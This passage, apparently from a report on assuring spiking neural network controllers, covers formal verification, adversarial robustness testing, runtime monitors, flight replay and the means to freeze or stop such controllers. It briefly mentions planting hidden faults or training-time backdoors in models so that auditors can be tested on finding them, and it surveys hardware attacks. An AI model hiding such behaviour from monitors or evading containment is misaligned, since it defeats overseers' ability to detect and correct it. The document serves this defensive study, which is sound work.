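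Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested their method on a model that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. AI agents had to work out what was wrong with the model, and those with access to the descriptions did better than those without. A similar test could help settle whether sparse spikes are easier to interpret. Researchers could train a spiking controller and a dense recurrent one to fly equally well, then plant the same hidden fault in both, such as a sharp turn whenever a certain pattern appears on the floor. They could then compare how often investigators find the cause in each controller.

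## Proving and testing what a spiking controller will do

Engineers who can't explain a controller may still be able to prove that it will never issue certain commands. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a network's output has some property for every input in a stated set, for example that thrust stays below a limit at all speeds up to two metres a second. A network is robust if small changes to its input cause only small changes to its output. Testing means running the network on chosen inputs and checking the results.

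Proofs, robustness and testing give different kinds of evidence for a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A proof covers every input in its set, but it applies to the real machine only if the mathematical model matches the chip. Robustness lets an engineer extend a good test result to nearby inputs. Testing includes the parts of the machine that nobody modelled, but it checks only a sample of cases. If 1,000 randomly chosen test flights all succeed, an engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of similar flights would fail. Rare errors in single commands are harder to rule out, because a controller that issues 200 commands a second and gets one in a million wrong makes an error only about once every 83 minutes.

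### A neuron just below its threshold

Spikes make all three harder because a tiny change in input can add or remove a spike. Suppose a neuron has a threshold of 1, a leak factor of 0.9 and a constant input. At step 3, its potential is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 times that input, so raising the input from 0.36 to 0.37 makes it spike at that step.

| Input per step | Potential at step 3 | First spike |
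| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.369 | 0.99999 | step 4 |
| 0.370 | 1.00270 | step 3 |

The inputs differ by 0.3%. In a three-step window, one neuron spikes and the other does not. In a latency code, the spike moves by a whole step. In a four-step rate code, the difference disappears because both neurons have fired once by then.

A dense neuron would pass on a change of about 0.3%, unless it quantises its activations, in which case its output also jumps from one level to the next. In a rate code, one extra spike changes a neuron's value by $1/T$ of its full range, so the jumps are largest in short time windows, which also save the most energy.

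*Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) argues that neurons with potentials close to the threshold are a key limit on the robustness of directly trained networks. One extra spike may do no harm in a drone, because the output layer adds up signals from many neurons and the motors respond slowly. A proof can't assume this, so it has to account for every neuron that might be near its threshold.

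### Causal pieces

Between jumps, a spiking network's output can vary smoothly. In *Causal pieces*, Dold and Petersen (2025) define a neuron's causal set as the senders whose spikes arrive before it fires. Tracing these sets back through the layers identifies the part of the network that caused the output. A causal piece is a region of inputs and weights in which that part stays the same. Dold and Petersen prove that, within a piece, the output spike times change by at most a fixed multiple of any small change in the input times or weights.

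In their model, each spike raises or lowers the potential gradually:

$$u(t) = \sum_j w_j\left(1 - e^{-(t-t_j)/\tau}\right)$$

The sum covers the spikes that have arrived by time $t$, where $w_j$ is a spike's weight, $t_j$ is its arrival time, and $\tau$ sets how quickly it takes effect. With $\tau = 1$ and a threshold of 1, a spike with a weight of 1.2 that arrives at time 0 makes the neuron fire at 1.792. A second spike, with a weight of −0.5, arrives at 1.80, too late to affect this. Delaying the first spike by 0.005 delays the output by 0.005. But if the second spike arrives at 1.79 instead of 1.80, the potential has only reached 0.9996, so it falls towards 0.7 and the neuron never fires.

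Dense networks with the usual activation function also compute piecewise functions, but their output doesn't jump at the boundaries between pieces. At a boundary in a spiking network, the timing of an output spike may stay continuous or jump, or the spike may disappear.

The proof requires a network without loops, so it doesn't cover the Delft group's drone, whose network has recurrent connections. It also assumes that neurons don't leak and that each spikes at most once, although Dold and Petersen describe a way to extend the idea to several spikes. The proof also requires continuous time, and spike times can't vary smoothly on a digital chip that advances in whole steps.

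A neuron with ten inputs has up to $2^{10} - 1 = 1{,}023$ possible causal sets, though many can never occur. Dold and Petersen also prove that, for most smooth functions, the error of a network with $p$ pieces can't fall faster than $1/p^2$. A precise controller may therefore need many pieces, which would create many boundaries where a spike's timing could jump. Dold and Petersen use the pieces to predict which networks will train well, not for verification. An engineer could also use them to check whether normal flight stays well inside one piece or keeps crossing boundaries.

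### Unrolling a network for a solver

To verify a spiking network, engineers write out a copy of it for each time step and link the copies through the membrane potentials. Gupta, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Configuring Safe Spiking Neural Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems through Formal Verification*, did this for controllers converted from dense networks. Their neurons send graded spikes. With a threshold of 1, a neuron whose potential reaches 4.6 sends a 4 and keeps 0.6. For neuron $i$ at step $t$, the constraints amount to

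$$A_{i,t} = \lfloor \max(0,\ \lambda P_{i,t-1} + S_{i,t}) \rfloor$$
$$P_{i,t} = \lambda P_{i,t-1} + S_{i,t} - A_{i,t}$$

where $S$ is the weighted input, $P$ the potential kept, $\lambda$ the leak factor and $A$ the size of the spike. The engineers then add the opposite of what they hope to prove, such as "the command exceeds its limit", and run a solver that searches for an input satisfying every constraint. If the solver establishes that none exists, the limit holds for all inputs in the set. If it finds one, the engineers have a concrete failure to study.

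Each neuron adds a yes-or-no variable and a whole-number variable at every step. A controller with 50 hidden neurons needs 200 of each for four steps and 1,000 for twenty. In the worst case, every extra yes-or-no variable doubles the number of combinations.

Interval bounds take much less computation than searching for a specific input. The engineer tracks only the lowest and highest value each potential could have, but these bounds can become too loose to be useful. Suppose a neuron without a leak has a threshold of 1 and a potential between 0.9 and 1.1, and then receives another 0.5. If it fires at the first step, it keeps at most 0.1 and can't fire at the second. If it doesn't fire at the first, it must fire at the second. Either way, it sends exactly one spike and ends between 0.4 and 0.6. Simple interval bounds don't track how the second step depends on the first, so they put the potential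 anywhere from 0 to 1 after each step and allow zero, one or two spikes. Over a long window, this uncertainty spreads through the layers.

### The largest networks verified

Gupta and colleagues tested five small controllers. They required each spiking controller's commands to stay within the range the original dense network could produce, for all inputs in a small starting region.

| Controller | Hidden neurons | Time steps | Result | Total run time |
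| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inverted pendulum | 10 | 10 | proved | 0.07 s |
| Double pendulum | 50 | 6 | proved | 3.7 s |
| Single pendulum | 50 | 4 | outside range | 0.19 s |
| Single pendulum | 50 | 20 | outside range | 9,963 s |
| Cruise control, three hidden layers | 60 | 5 | outside range | 7,902 s |

A second cruise controller, with five hidden layers, also left its range. For the single pendulum, a window five times as long took about 53,000 times as long to analyse. The run times for failures include repeated solver calls to find how far the commands could go, so they aren't directly comparable with the run times for proofs.

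The spiking controller could exceed the dense controller's range even when its average error was low. The single pendulum's dense controller kept its command between −0.781 and −0.543. With 20 steps, the spiking version had an average squared error of only 0.001, but its command could reach about −0.510. As with Astrobee, an assurance about the dense controller didn't carry over to the converted one.

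Keeping commands within the range is also a weak safety property. A controller could stay within it while pushing the pendulum the wrong way, and a command slightly outside it might be harmless. Each proof covers a single command from a network whose potentials start at zero. Gupta and colleagues leave the combined behaviour of controller and pendulum to future work.

Memory between commands would greatly increase the number of cases to check. The single-pendulum controller has two inputs. If each were an eight-bit sensor reading, there would be 65,536 combinations, and an engineer could run them all. If the controller kept its state across four commands, there would be about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ input sequences.

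Testing every case can be faster than using a solver. Seong, Kim and Ko (2024), in *Towards Efficient Formal Verification of Spiking Neural Network*, checked whether slight changes to images of digits or clothing could change a network's answer. With rate codes, checks on 13 of 14 clothing images timed out after more than 40 hours, even for a network with ten hidden neurons and five time steps. With a latency code, a solver took an average of 4.7 hours to prove that slight changes to a digit would not change the answer of a network with 20 hidden neurons, while testing every altered image took 0.17 seconds.

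This direct search handled the largest spiking network in these studies, with 512 hidden neurons and 256 time steps. But the changes it covered were tiny, since moving one pixel's spike by one step out of 256 corresponds to a brightness change of about 0.4%. A 784-pixel image has at most 1,568 such changes, and the search took 5 seconds. Allowing a total shift of two steps raises the limit to about 1.2 million cases, and the search took 29 minutes. A total shift of three steps could produce more than 600 million cases.

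Sigma-delta networks have the same difficulty with long windows. In *Modeling and Verification of Sigma Delta Neural Networks*, Das (2025) used a solver to check networks that read a sequence of digit images and answer by majority vote. Blanking one frame out of four could change the answer for six of ten sequences. Adding interval bounds made the solver up to 3.5 times faster, but with 13 of 32 frames blanked, eight of ten runs still exceeded the one-hour limit. When Das allowed changes to individual pixels, every run with 16 or 32 frames timed out.

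Some researchers model neurons that fire at random and calculate the probability of each outcome. *Probabilistic Modeling of Spiking Neural Networks with Contract-Based Verification* (2025) aims to prove properties of small circuits and combine them into guarantees for larger networks. *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) reports that earlier methods are all limited by the number of possible states. Ten neurons with 256 possible potentials each have about $10^{24}$ joint states.

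### Why dense networks are easier to verify

Exact verification is hard for dense networks too. The problem is NP-hard for networks with the usual activation function, as *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) notes, so no known method is fast in every case. Verifiers therefore enclose each activation between two straight lines and carry these bounds through the network. *BaB-prob* (2025) notes that this calculation runs well in parallel on GPUs. If the bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and computes new bounds for each.

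Bounding a neuron's output between straight lines works much better for dense networks than for spiking ones. If a dense neuron's input lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, the lines never need to be more than $\varepsilon$ apart, so halving the input range halves the uncertainty. But where a spiking neuron's potential might cross the threshold, the lines must be at least 1 apart, no matter how narrow the range of possible potentials is. The verifier also has to account for this at every time step.

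Tools for dense controllers can also track the machine's movement. Gupta and colleagues used one to calculate their safe ranges, and *Closing the Loop* (2026) uses linear bounds and case splitting for dense networks in feedback with a physical system. Gupta and colleagues' proofs for spiking controllers cover much less, although those controllers are no larger than the dense ones.

A quantised dense network would be a fairer comparison, since rounding also creates jumps. But over 20 steps, a neuron with one-bit spikes has about a million possible firing patterns, while the matching neuron in the quantised network has 21 activation levels. If the theorem by Yan and colleagues applies, an engineer could verify the quantised network instead, but would first have to prove that the theorem's assumptions hold for every input in the set.

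### Resistance to perturbed inputs

An adversarial attack makes a small, deliberately chosen change to an input to cause an error. Engineers use such attacks as tests because they can find failures that random tests miss. Some spiking networks seem to resist them without special training. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) found that one such family did about as well as several published defences. Another spiking family didn't, so spikes alone can't explain the result. The study also found that greater robustness came with lower accuracy on unaltered images.

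A network can also appear robust because the attack was poor. Attack software usually follows gradients to find a harmful change, and on a spiking network it needs surrogate gradients, just as training does. If the surrogate is too steep or too shallow, the search can miss a harmful change that exists.

*Attacking the Spike* (2022) found that the choice of surrogate gradient greatly affected how often attacks succeeded. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (2023) criticised earlier studies for attacking networks only with the surrogate used in training, and instead tried several on each image. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that testing with only the training surrogate can give "a false sense of security".

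Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, adjusted the surrogate's steepness for each neuron, time step and image during the search, and also improved the search method. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded on CIFAR-10 when no pixel could change by more than about 3% of its range. All four networks had been trained to resist attacks.

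| Training method | Training surrogate, standard search | Adaptive surrogate, improved search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard adversarial training | 75.4% | 88.4% |
| With limits on each layer's sensitivity | 70.8% | 86.4% |
| With a penalty that makes gradients sparse | 60.8% | 77.0% |
| TRADES, which balances accuracy and robustness | 66.3% | 79.6% |

Sparse gradients still helped, so that method's advantage wasn't just an effect of weak attacks. But all four networks were less robust than they had appeared. The largest correction was for a network with a different kind of neuron, against which one earlier attack method succeeded 45% of the time and the new method succeeded 98.6% of the time.

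Even the new figures may be too favourable to the networks, because the attacks' success rates were still rising slightly after 1,000 search steps. Wang and colleagues also think weak attacks have harmed training. Developers usually train robust spiking networks against attacks that take 5 to 10 search steps and use the ordinary surrogate, so the networks learn to resist attacks that are far from the worst case. Xu, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Role of Temporal Granularity in the Robustness* that most tests average gradients over time and so could miss weaknesses that depend on when spikes occur.

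Longer windows seemed to help. The attack success rate against standard adversarial training fell from 88.4% with four time steps to 79.7% with eight. This would fit the fact that a longer rate code changes in smaller jumps. However, a longer window also uses more energy and makes a proof harder.

Wang and colleagues didn't attack dense networks, so their results don't show whether spiking networks are more robust than dense ones. They also tested image classifiers, not controllers. For now, an engineer shouldn't treat spiking as a defence in a safety case, and should ask which surrogates a robustness test used.

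### From the model to the chip

A proof about a network with real-valued weights may not hold on a chip that rounds them. Suppose a neuron fires only when its potential exceeds 1, and it receives three spikes, each with a weight of one third. Its potential reaches exactly 1, so it doesn't fire. If the chip stores weights in steps of 1/128, each weight becomes 43/128, the total is about 1.008, and the neuron fires. Solvers can make similar errors. *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (2024) warns that activations with a jump can cause serious numerical errors in the kind of solver that Gupta and colleagues used. The safest approach is to verify the network using the chip's exact integer arithmetic.

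On a deterministic digital chip, the same weights, starting state and inputs at the same steps always give the same result, so an engineer can replay a failure and test a fix. Not every digital system is this repeatable. SpiNNaker2's cores can get out of phase under heavy load, and the plug-inserting robot arm controlled by Loihi 2 behaved differently when the compiler changed the network's layout. A safety case for such a system has to cover the possible timings, or the system has to be designed so that they don't vary.

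Analog chips need a proof that covers a range of weights. For example, four spikes with a weight of 0.24 each bring a neuron to 0.96, below its threshold of 1. If each weight varies independently between devices with a standard deviation of 5%, about one copy of this neuron in twenty would fire. Testing one chip is therefore weak evidence about the next, and drift can make even the tested chip's results out of date. Dold and Petersen's result could help because it covers small changes in weights as well as inputs, but the output can still jump when a weight error moves the network into another causal piece.

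Hardware faults can cause much larger changes. Flipping the top bit of a signed eight-bit weight turns 5 into −123. Dense networks have this problem too, and in both cases the chip can check its weights against a stored checksum. A spiking network also has membrane potentials, which can't be checked this way because they change constantly. With a leak factor of 0.9, an error in a potential fades to below 1% of its original size in 44 steps if it doesn't change any spikes. Without a leak, it can remain indefinitely.

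### Deliberate interference

Attackers may also target the hardware. *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks that infer secrets from a chip's power use or timing, cause faults, or use malicious circuits added during manufacture. It also covers altered inputs, hidden behaviours planted during training, and the recovery of private data from a trained network. Most of these threats also apply to conventional AI hardware, but Sorrentino and colleagues argue that event-driven processing and device variability create additional ways to attack neuromorphic systems.

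Device variation can also be useful for security. Small manufacturing differences can act as a fingerprint for authenticating a drone's chip, and random switching in memristors can supply random numbers for encryption. But device variation also makes it harder to prove how the drone's controller will behave.

Sorrentino and colleagues classify studies by whether researchers used simulations, reprogrammable chips or manufactured neuromorphic devices. They note that device studies often report robustness without defining what an attacker knows or can access, and a safety case needs both details. A defence that works in a simulation with ideal memristors might fail on devices that drift. A controller that resists random noise may also fail when an attacker chooses the disturbance.

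## Monitoring a spiking controller while it runs

Engineers formally verify and test a controller before it goes into use, so they can miss problems that appear later, such as a sensor wearing out or a carpet they never tested it on. A monitor, usually another program, has to detect these problems during operation. Sparse activity reduces some of the monitoring work because there are fewer events to record, but it also makes it harder to distinguish a network that is correctly silent from one that has stopped working.

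### Signals an overseer can watch

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor inputs | unfamiliar conditions, some broken sensors | how the network responds |
| Commands | erratic or dangerous control, whatever the cause | problems that haven't reached the output yet |
| Spike counts | unusual activity in a neuron or layer | the order and timing of spikes |
| Full spike trains | order and timing | potentials building up below the threshold |
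| Membrane potentials | each neuron's present state | how it reached that state |
| Weights | learning, memory errors | faults anywhere else |
| Power draw | a crashed or extremely overactive chip | most smaller changes |

The first two require no access to the chip's internals and work equally well for a dense controller.

The total spike count can stay the same when a network's output changes greatly. *Solving Sparse Finite Element Problems on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2025) describes a spiking network on Loihi 2 that solves systems of equations. When the researchers reversed the sign of the problem, activity moved from one set of neurons to the complementary set. If both sets fire equally often, the total stays the same even though the answer has reversed. In a drone, a similar change could turn a command to go left into a command to go right.

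Power draw is an even coarser signal. According to *A Long Short-Term Memory for AI Applications in Spike-based Neuromorphic Hardware* (2021), Loihi's voltage regulators report power during operation, and Intel's software splits it into static and dynamic power and estimates how much the neuromorphic cores and the conventional processors each use. But even when processing a recording of fast flight, the Delft group's network raised its test board's power to less than 1% above idle.

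The duration of each time step may be a better measure of overall activity, since a Loihi chip moves to the next step only when every core has finished. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) ran a model of a fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, on 12 chips. When they raised the average firing rate from 0.5 to 40 spikes a second, the time per step rose from 19 to 579 microseconds. A monitor that timed each step could detect a burst like this and warn that the next command might be late.

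### Reading out a Loihi chip

Current chips let users read most of these signals, at least in small networks. *Event-based attention and tracking on neuromorphic hardware* (2019) describes software probes on the first Loihi that can record spikes, membrane potentials, input currents, weights and the traces that learning rules use. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) compares spike trains and membrane potentials from Loihi 2 with those of a reference simulation, neuron by neuron.

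Larger networks can have more neurons than the chip has spike counters. Wang and colleagues had 992 counters per Loihi 2 chip for about 11,500 neurons, and only 224 of the counters could also store a number sent with the spike. They used one of these 224 for each core and had every neuron send its index when it fired. If several neurons on a core fired in the same step, the counter registered all the spikes but kept only the last index.

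This method lost less than 0.1% of spikes, but only about 0.3% of the neurons were active at all in that experiment. Each core held about 96 neurons. If 5% of them fired independently at every step, a core would produce 4.8 spikes per step and the counter would identify at most one, so about four in five would be lost. Using all 224 counters would still lose nearly two thirds of the spikes.

Recording also slows the chip, because the counters run on its conventional processors and the network has to synchronise with them. Wang and colleagues called the slowdown significant and switched the counters off for their speed tests. They mentioned a newer way to send spikes directly to another computer without making the network wait, but it wasn't generally available then. *Solving a steady-state PDE using spiking networks and neuromorphic hardware* (2020) reports that continuous readout slowed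 the first Loihi "dramatically". For a drone that needs a command every five milliseconds, the delay could matter more than the energy or storage. Recording can also disturb a sensitive network, as it did in the plug-inserting robot arm.

### How much data a recording takes

Suppose a controller has 30,000 neurons and runs 1,000 steps a second, and 5% of its neurons fire at each step. It produces 30,000 × 1,000 × 0.05 = 1.5 million spikes a second. A log that stores a 32-bit address for each spike grows by 48 megabits a second.

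| Record | Data rate (Mbit/s) | Storage per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spike count of each neuron, ten times a second | 2.1 | 0.9 GB |
| One bit per neuron per step | 30 | 13.5 GB |
| A 32-bit address for each spike | 48 | 21.6 GB |
| 8-bit activations of a dense network of the same size | 240 | 108 GB |
| 24-bit membrane potentials | 720 | 324 GB |

The spike log is a fifth the size of the dense log. At this firing rate, it would be smaller still if it stored a one or zero for every neuron instead of the address of each neuron that fired. One bit per neuron takes less space than 32-bit addresses whenever more than 1 in 32 neurons (about 3%) fire at each step.

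The comparison also assumes that the dense network runs 1,000 times a second. If the spiking controller takes five steps to produce each command, a dense controller needs only 200 passes a second to match that rate, and its log comes to 48 megabits a second, the same as the spike log. The dense log would contain every activation, whereas the spike log would leave out the membrane potentials. Recording the potentials as well takes 15 times as much data as recording spike addresses alone.

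### Replaying a flight from its inputs

Storing the potentials is often unnecessary. If the chip is deterministic and its weights are frozen, an investigator with the starting state and the logged inputs can replay the flight on the ground, as slowly as necessary and with every probe switched on, and recover every potential, spike and command.

The inputs take much less space. At 32 bits per event, the camera on the Delft group's drone would produce about 1.2 megabits a second in fast flight. Saving the full state from time to time lets an investigator start the replay near the incident rather than at take-off. For the 30,000-neuron controller, each copy of the membrane potentials takes 90 kilobytes.

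The log must record the chip's own time step for each input. The saved state must include the membrane potentials and the input totals that cores have built up for the next step. The investigator also needs the same compiled layout and a chip whose cores stay synchronized.

Replaying the flight in a simulator is riskier than replaying it on the same type of chip. The spike rates Wang and colleagues measured on Loihi 2 differed visibly from those in their reference simulation. One cause was that they had capped the largest weights to fit the chip, which changed only 0.007% of the weights but made a group of neurons fire too often. A simulator that included the caps and a change in how inputs reached the network matched the chip's results.

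If a controller learns on the chip, the investigator also needs the starting weights, the learning rule and its internal traces, any reward or label signals, and the state of the random number generator if the rule uses one. *Brian2Loihi* (2021), which describes a software emulator of the first Loihi chip, reports that the same network configuration always gives the same rounding on the chip. The emulator's developers had no access to the mechanism behind this pseudo-random rounding, so the emulator reproduces it only on average. An outside investigator would therefore need the chip itself or the manufacturer's help to reproduce the rounding exactly.

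Analog noise makes exact replay impossible, even on the same device, but an investigator can still check whether two runs are similar. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* gives a method that could be adapted for this. It divides the distance between the chip's spike trains and the reference by the distance between the chip's spike trains and random ones with the same firing rates. A ratio below 1 means that the match is better than firing rates alone would produce. This is useful evidence, but it can't establish exactly which spike led to a crash.

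### Spike counts as an alarm

A monitor can raise an alarm during operation by comparing the network's activity with its normal patterns. Martinez Seras, Del Ser and colleagues (2022) tested this on small image classifiers in *A Novel Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection Approach for Spiking Neural Networks*. For each class, they recorded how often each hidden neuron fired for 1,000 training images, grouped similar firing patterns and stored a typical pattern for each group. An image counted as unfamiliar if its pattern was too far from the stored ones.

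The table shows the share of unfamiliar images the monitor missed when it raised false alarms on 5% of familiar ones.

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Missed, fully connected network | Missed, convolutional network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | photographs | 1.4% | 27.1% |
| Digits | characters from 50 alphabets | 88.9% | 11.5% |
| Latin letters | photographs | 3.7% | 94.3% |
| Japanese characters | clothing | 66.1% | 77.1% |

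The monitor almost always detected photographs in one network trained on letters and almost never in the other. An engineer would have to test such a monitor separately for each controller, with many kinds of unfamiliar input.

Monitors that used only the classifier's output missed different kinds of input. In the fully connected network trained on digits, the best of them missed 80.6% of the photographs but only 28.3% of the characters from other alphabets. Using both kinds of monitor would therefore catch more, but the false-alarm rate could be as high as 10%.

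Even a 5% false-alarm rate is too high for a controller that issues 200 commands a second, because it means ten false alarms a second. Waiting for five unusual readings in a row would take only 25 milliseconds and, if the errors were independent, would reduce false alarms to about one every four and a half hours. But consecutive sensor readings are very similar, so a harmless pattern that triggers one false alarm would probably trigger several in a row.

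### What silence means

A sensor or neuron can be silent because nothing is wrong, but also because it has failed, because a change was too small to trigger a spike, or because the spike was lost on the way. This weakens part of the appeal of an event-driven monitor, which is that silence seems to mean all is well. *RescueSNN* (2023) describes hardware faults that can make a neuron fire continuously, if they affect its reset circuit, or silence it permanently, if they affect its spike generator. Continuous firing is easy to notice, but permanent silence can go unnoticed for a long time in a neuron that rarely fires anyway.

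Song, Schirmer and Sahoo (2026), in *Circuit Theory-Informed AI for Condition Monitoring in Power Electronics*, show how a spiking network can miss small changes. They simulated one that estimates transistor wear in a power converter from fluctuations in the converter's current. In their latency code, an input below the threshold never produces a spike, however long it lasts. They advise setting the lowest threshold well above the noise to prevent spurious spikes. This reduces false alarms, but the neuron would then stay silent during early wear that changes the current by less than the noise.

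*Online Reliable Anomaly Detection via Neuromorphic Sensing and Communications* (Shiraishi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a central reader that queries a few wireless sensors at a time and decides whether something unusual is happening. The reader converts the sensors' spikes into a number that averages at most 1 in normal conditions, so a value of 20 or more occurs in at most 5% of normal periods. The method limits the share of alarms that are false, and this share stayed below the chosen limit in every simulated scenario.

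However, the test assumes that anomalies make sensors fire more, so a dead sensor looks exceptionally normal. The radio link can also lose spikes, and the reader receives nothing from sensors it hasn't queried. In some systems, a drop in spikes indicates an anomaly. Banerjee, Rounak and colleagues (2025) found in *Neuromorphic computing for anomaly detection in a laser powder bed fusion process* that their network spiked less often where a metal 3D printer had produced a defect.

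Silence is evidence of a fault only if a working sensor would have been expected to fire. Suppose a sensor has a 2% chance of sending a spike in each time slot under normal conditions. The chance of 100 silent slots is $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%, so this isn't strong evidence of a fault. The chance of 1,000 silent slots is about two in a billion, so the sensor has almost certainly failed. But if a healthy sensor sends nothing when its input doesn't change, even a long silence could mean either a failed sensor or an unchanging input.

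The simplest remedy is a heartbeat, a signal that a component sends at regular intervals even when it has no new data. If 1,000 sensors each send a 32-bit heartbeat ten times a second, they add only 0.32 megabits a second. In a sigma-delta network, the heartbeat should carry the neuron's full current value. Otherwise, a single lost message leaves the receiver's running total wrong from then on.

A heartbeat tests only the parts that produce and carry it, so a camera's communication circuit could keep sending one after every pixel had failed. A stronger test gives the system a known input, such as a flash of light in front of the camera, and checks for the expected spikes. *SpikeFI* (2024), which presents a tool for simulating faults in spiking networks, notes that engineers can replay compact sets of test inputs periodically or when the chip is idle. If the controller keeps its state between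 commands, the chip has to save that state before the test and restore it afterwards, or the test could alter the next command.

### Neuromorphic chips as monitors

Event-driven hardware can also monitor a machine, whatever kind of controller it has. Such a monitor runs all the time and seldom detects anything, so it should suit hardware that saves energy when little happens.

In July 2026, researchers at Northwestern University and their colleagues announced a device modeled on the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in coordination and reflexes. *Cerebellum-Inspired Memtransistors Enable Emergent Differentiation for Hardware-Efficient Novelty Detection* (Dravid, Sangwan and colleagues, 2026) describes a transistor that also acts as memory and switches between two modes when the voltage is reversed. In one mode, its response to repeated signals gradually strengthens. In the other, the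 response starts strong and then fades. Northwestern University's *AI gets a cerebellum* (2026) explains that the two responses balance each other during normal activity and that a surprising event upsets the balance.

On heart recordings, the system flagged irregular beats within a fifth of a heartbeat, with 98% accuracy and about 10,000 times fewer operations than a transformer. But Live Science's *New AI chip mimics the human brain's capacity for split-second motor control* reports that the researchers measured individual devices and then simulated a network of them, so these results don't come from a complete chip. A transformer is also a computationally heavy baseline for this task.

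Neither account gives a false-alarm rate, and accuracy alone can't replace one. A heart beating 70 times a minute beats about 100,000 times a day, so if the detector wrongly flagged 2% of normal beats, it would raise about 2,000 false alarms daily. If 2% of the beats in a test were irregular, a detector that never raised an alarm would also be 98% accurate. The device also can't yet learn to ignore a recurring event, so a harmless but unusual rhythm could set it off repeatedly.

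Banerjee and colleagues looked for faults in 3D printing, using test data from parts printed with reduced laser power in one to nine layers. A group of 500 spiking neurons smoothed the readings from three light sensors so that the dips caused by the lower power stood out. The F1 score in the table combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of faults caught, where 1 is perfect.

| Filter | Plasma sensor | Infrared sensor | Laser sensor |
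| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spiking network | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Moving average | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Gaussian smoothing | 1.00 | not given | 0.82 |

A moving average, a far simpler calculation, did better than the spiking network on two of the three sensors. The researchers also chose different smoothing settings for the spiking network for different drops in laser power. It might lack that advantage in a factory, where an operator wouldn't know in advance how serious the next fault would be. The signal was noisier on Loihi than on an ordinary processor, and the study gives no separate false-alarm rate. Its energy figures, 0.82 microjoules per inference on Loihi and 0.6 on a GPU, are estimates.

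Nesbit, Vergara and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Low-Power, Neuromorphic, Acoustic Anomaly Detection for Persistent Machine Monitoring*, because they measured a complete network on Loihi 2. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and then reconstructs its input, on the sounds of a toy car without faults. It reconstructs unfamiliar sounds poorly, so a large reconstruction error suggests a fault.

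On clean recordings, a faulty car scored higher than a healthy one in 99.6% of random pairs. This fell to 79.9% on noisy recordings, and to 64.7% for healthy cars in changed conditions, such as a different speed or load. Nesbit and colleagues also measured performance at false-alarm rates from 0 to 10%. Assuming they used the standard scaling, the monitor caught an average of 96% of faults over this range on clean recordings and about 32% on noisy ones. With one score a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean 864 false alarms a day.

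The monitor used 126 times less dynamic energy per score than a data-centre GPU. This saving did not come from sparse events, because the chip performed about 300,000 synaptic operations per score and the autoencoder has about 300,000 weights, so nearly every connection was active each time.

The energy per score is also based on running the system at full speed, thousands of times faster than the sound arrives. Each score covers one second of sound. If the monitor produced one score a second, static power would account for almost all its energy. Nesbit and colleagues estimate that a single-chip system draws 1.78 watts of static power, mostly for the conventional processor beside the chip. A 100-milliwatt microcontroller could perform 300,000 multiply-accumulates well within a second, so it would probably be more efficient here.

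### The energy cost of watching

Published measurements rarely include the energy or time that monitoring takes. *Solving Sparse Finite Element Problems on Neuromorphic Hardware* measured energy with all input and output turned off, and Wang and colleagues turned off recording for their speed tests.

A rough calculation for the Delft group's drone suggests when recording would cancel out the energy savings. The drone's network uses about 5.4 milliwatts above idle, on top of about 56 milliwatts of static power. The calculation assumes that moving one bit off the chip and storing it takes a nanojoule, though a radio link could need far more.

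| Record | Data rate (Mbit/s) | Added power | Increase in total power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera events, for replay | 1.2 | 1.2 mW | 2% |
| One bit per neuron per step | 5.8 | 5.8 mW | 9% |
| 24-bit membrane potentials | 138 | 138 mW | 225% |

Recording every spike would double the network's dynamic energy but add little to the total, because static power is so high. On a chip with very low static power, the same log would cancel much more of the energy saving. Recording every membrane potential would more than triple the total on either chip. For the much smaller spiking Crazyflie controller, even recording every potential would take less than a milliwatt.

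The chip can also summarise its activity before sending anything out. *Solving a steady-state PDE using spiking networks and neuromorphic hardware* avoided continuous readout by adding up events in the potentials of neurons that don't leak and reading those potentials only at the end. A monitor could do the same for each layer and read the totals ten times a second. For the 30,000-neuron controller, sending every spike to one counter would add 1.5 million synaptic events a second, which would use about 0.035 milliwatts at 23 pJ each. These totals would miss a change in which neurons fire, so the chip would need separate counters for groups of neurons that affect different commands.

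Moving data can also use energy indirectly, by making the chip wait. When Nesbit and colleagues sent inputs over Ethernet instead of loading them beforehand, dynamic energy per score rose by only 5%, but total energy rose from 0.82 to 4.55 mJ. Each score took almost six times as long, and all 16 chips on the board drew static power throughout. A flight controller that stays on between commands wouldn't use this extra energy as long as it met its deadlines. Engineers can check this only by measuring the controller's speed and power with its monitor on.

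## Limiting, freezing and stopping a neuromorphic controller

An alarm only helps if someone or something can act on it. Containing a learned controller means being able to limit its commands, freeze its weights, save and restore its state, cut its power, and find every deployed copy. Kashif and colleagues describe neuromorphic systems as harder to freeze and replicate than other AI, which is largely true of analog devices but mostly false of digital chips.

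| Ability | Dense network on a microcontroller | Digital neuromorphic chip | Analog device |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limit the commands | yes, from outside the network | yes, from outside the network | yes, from outside the network |
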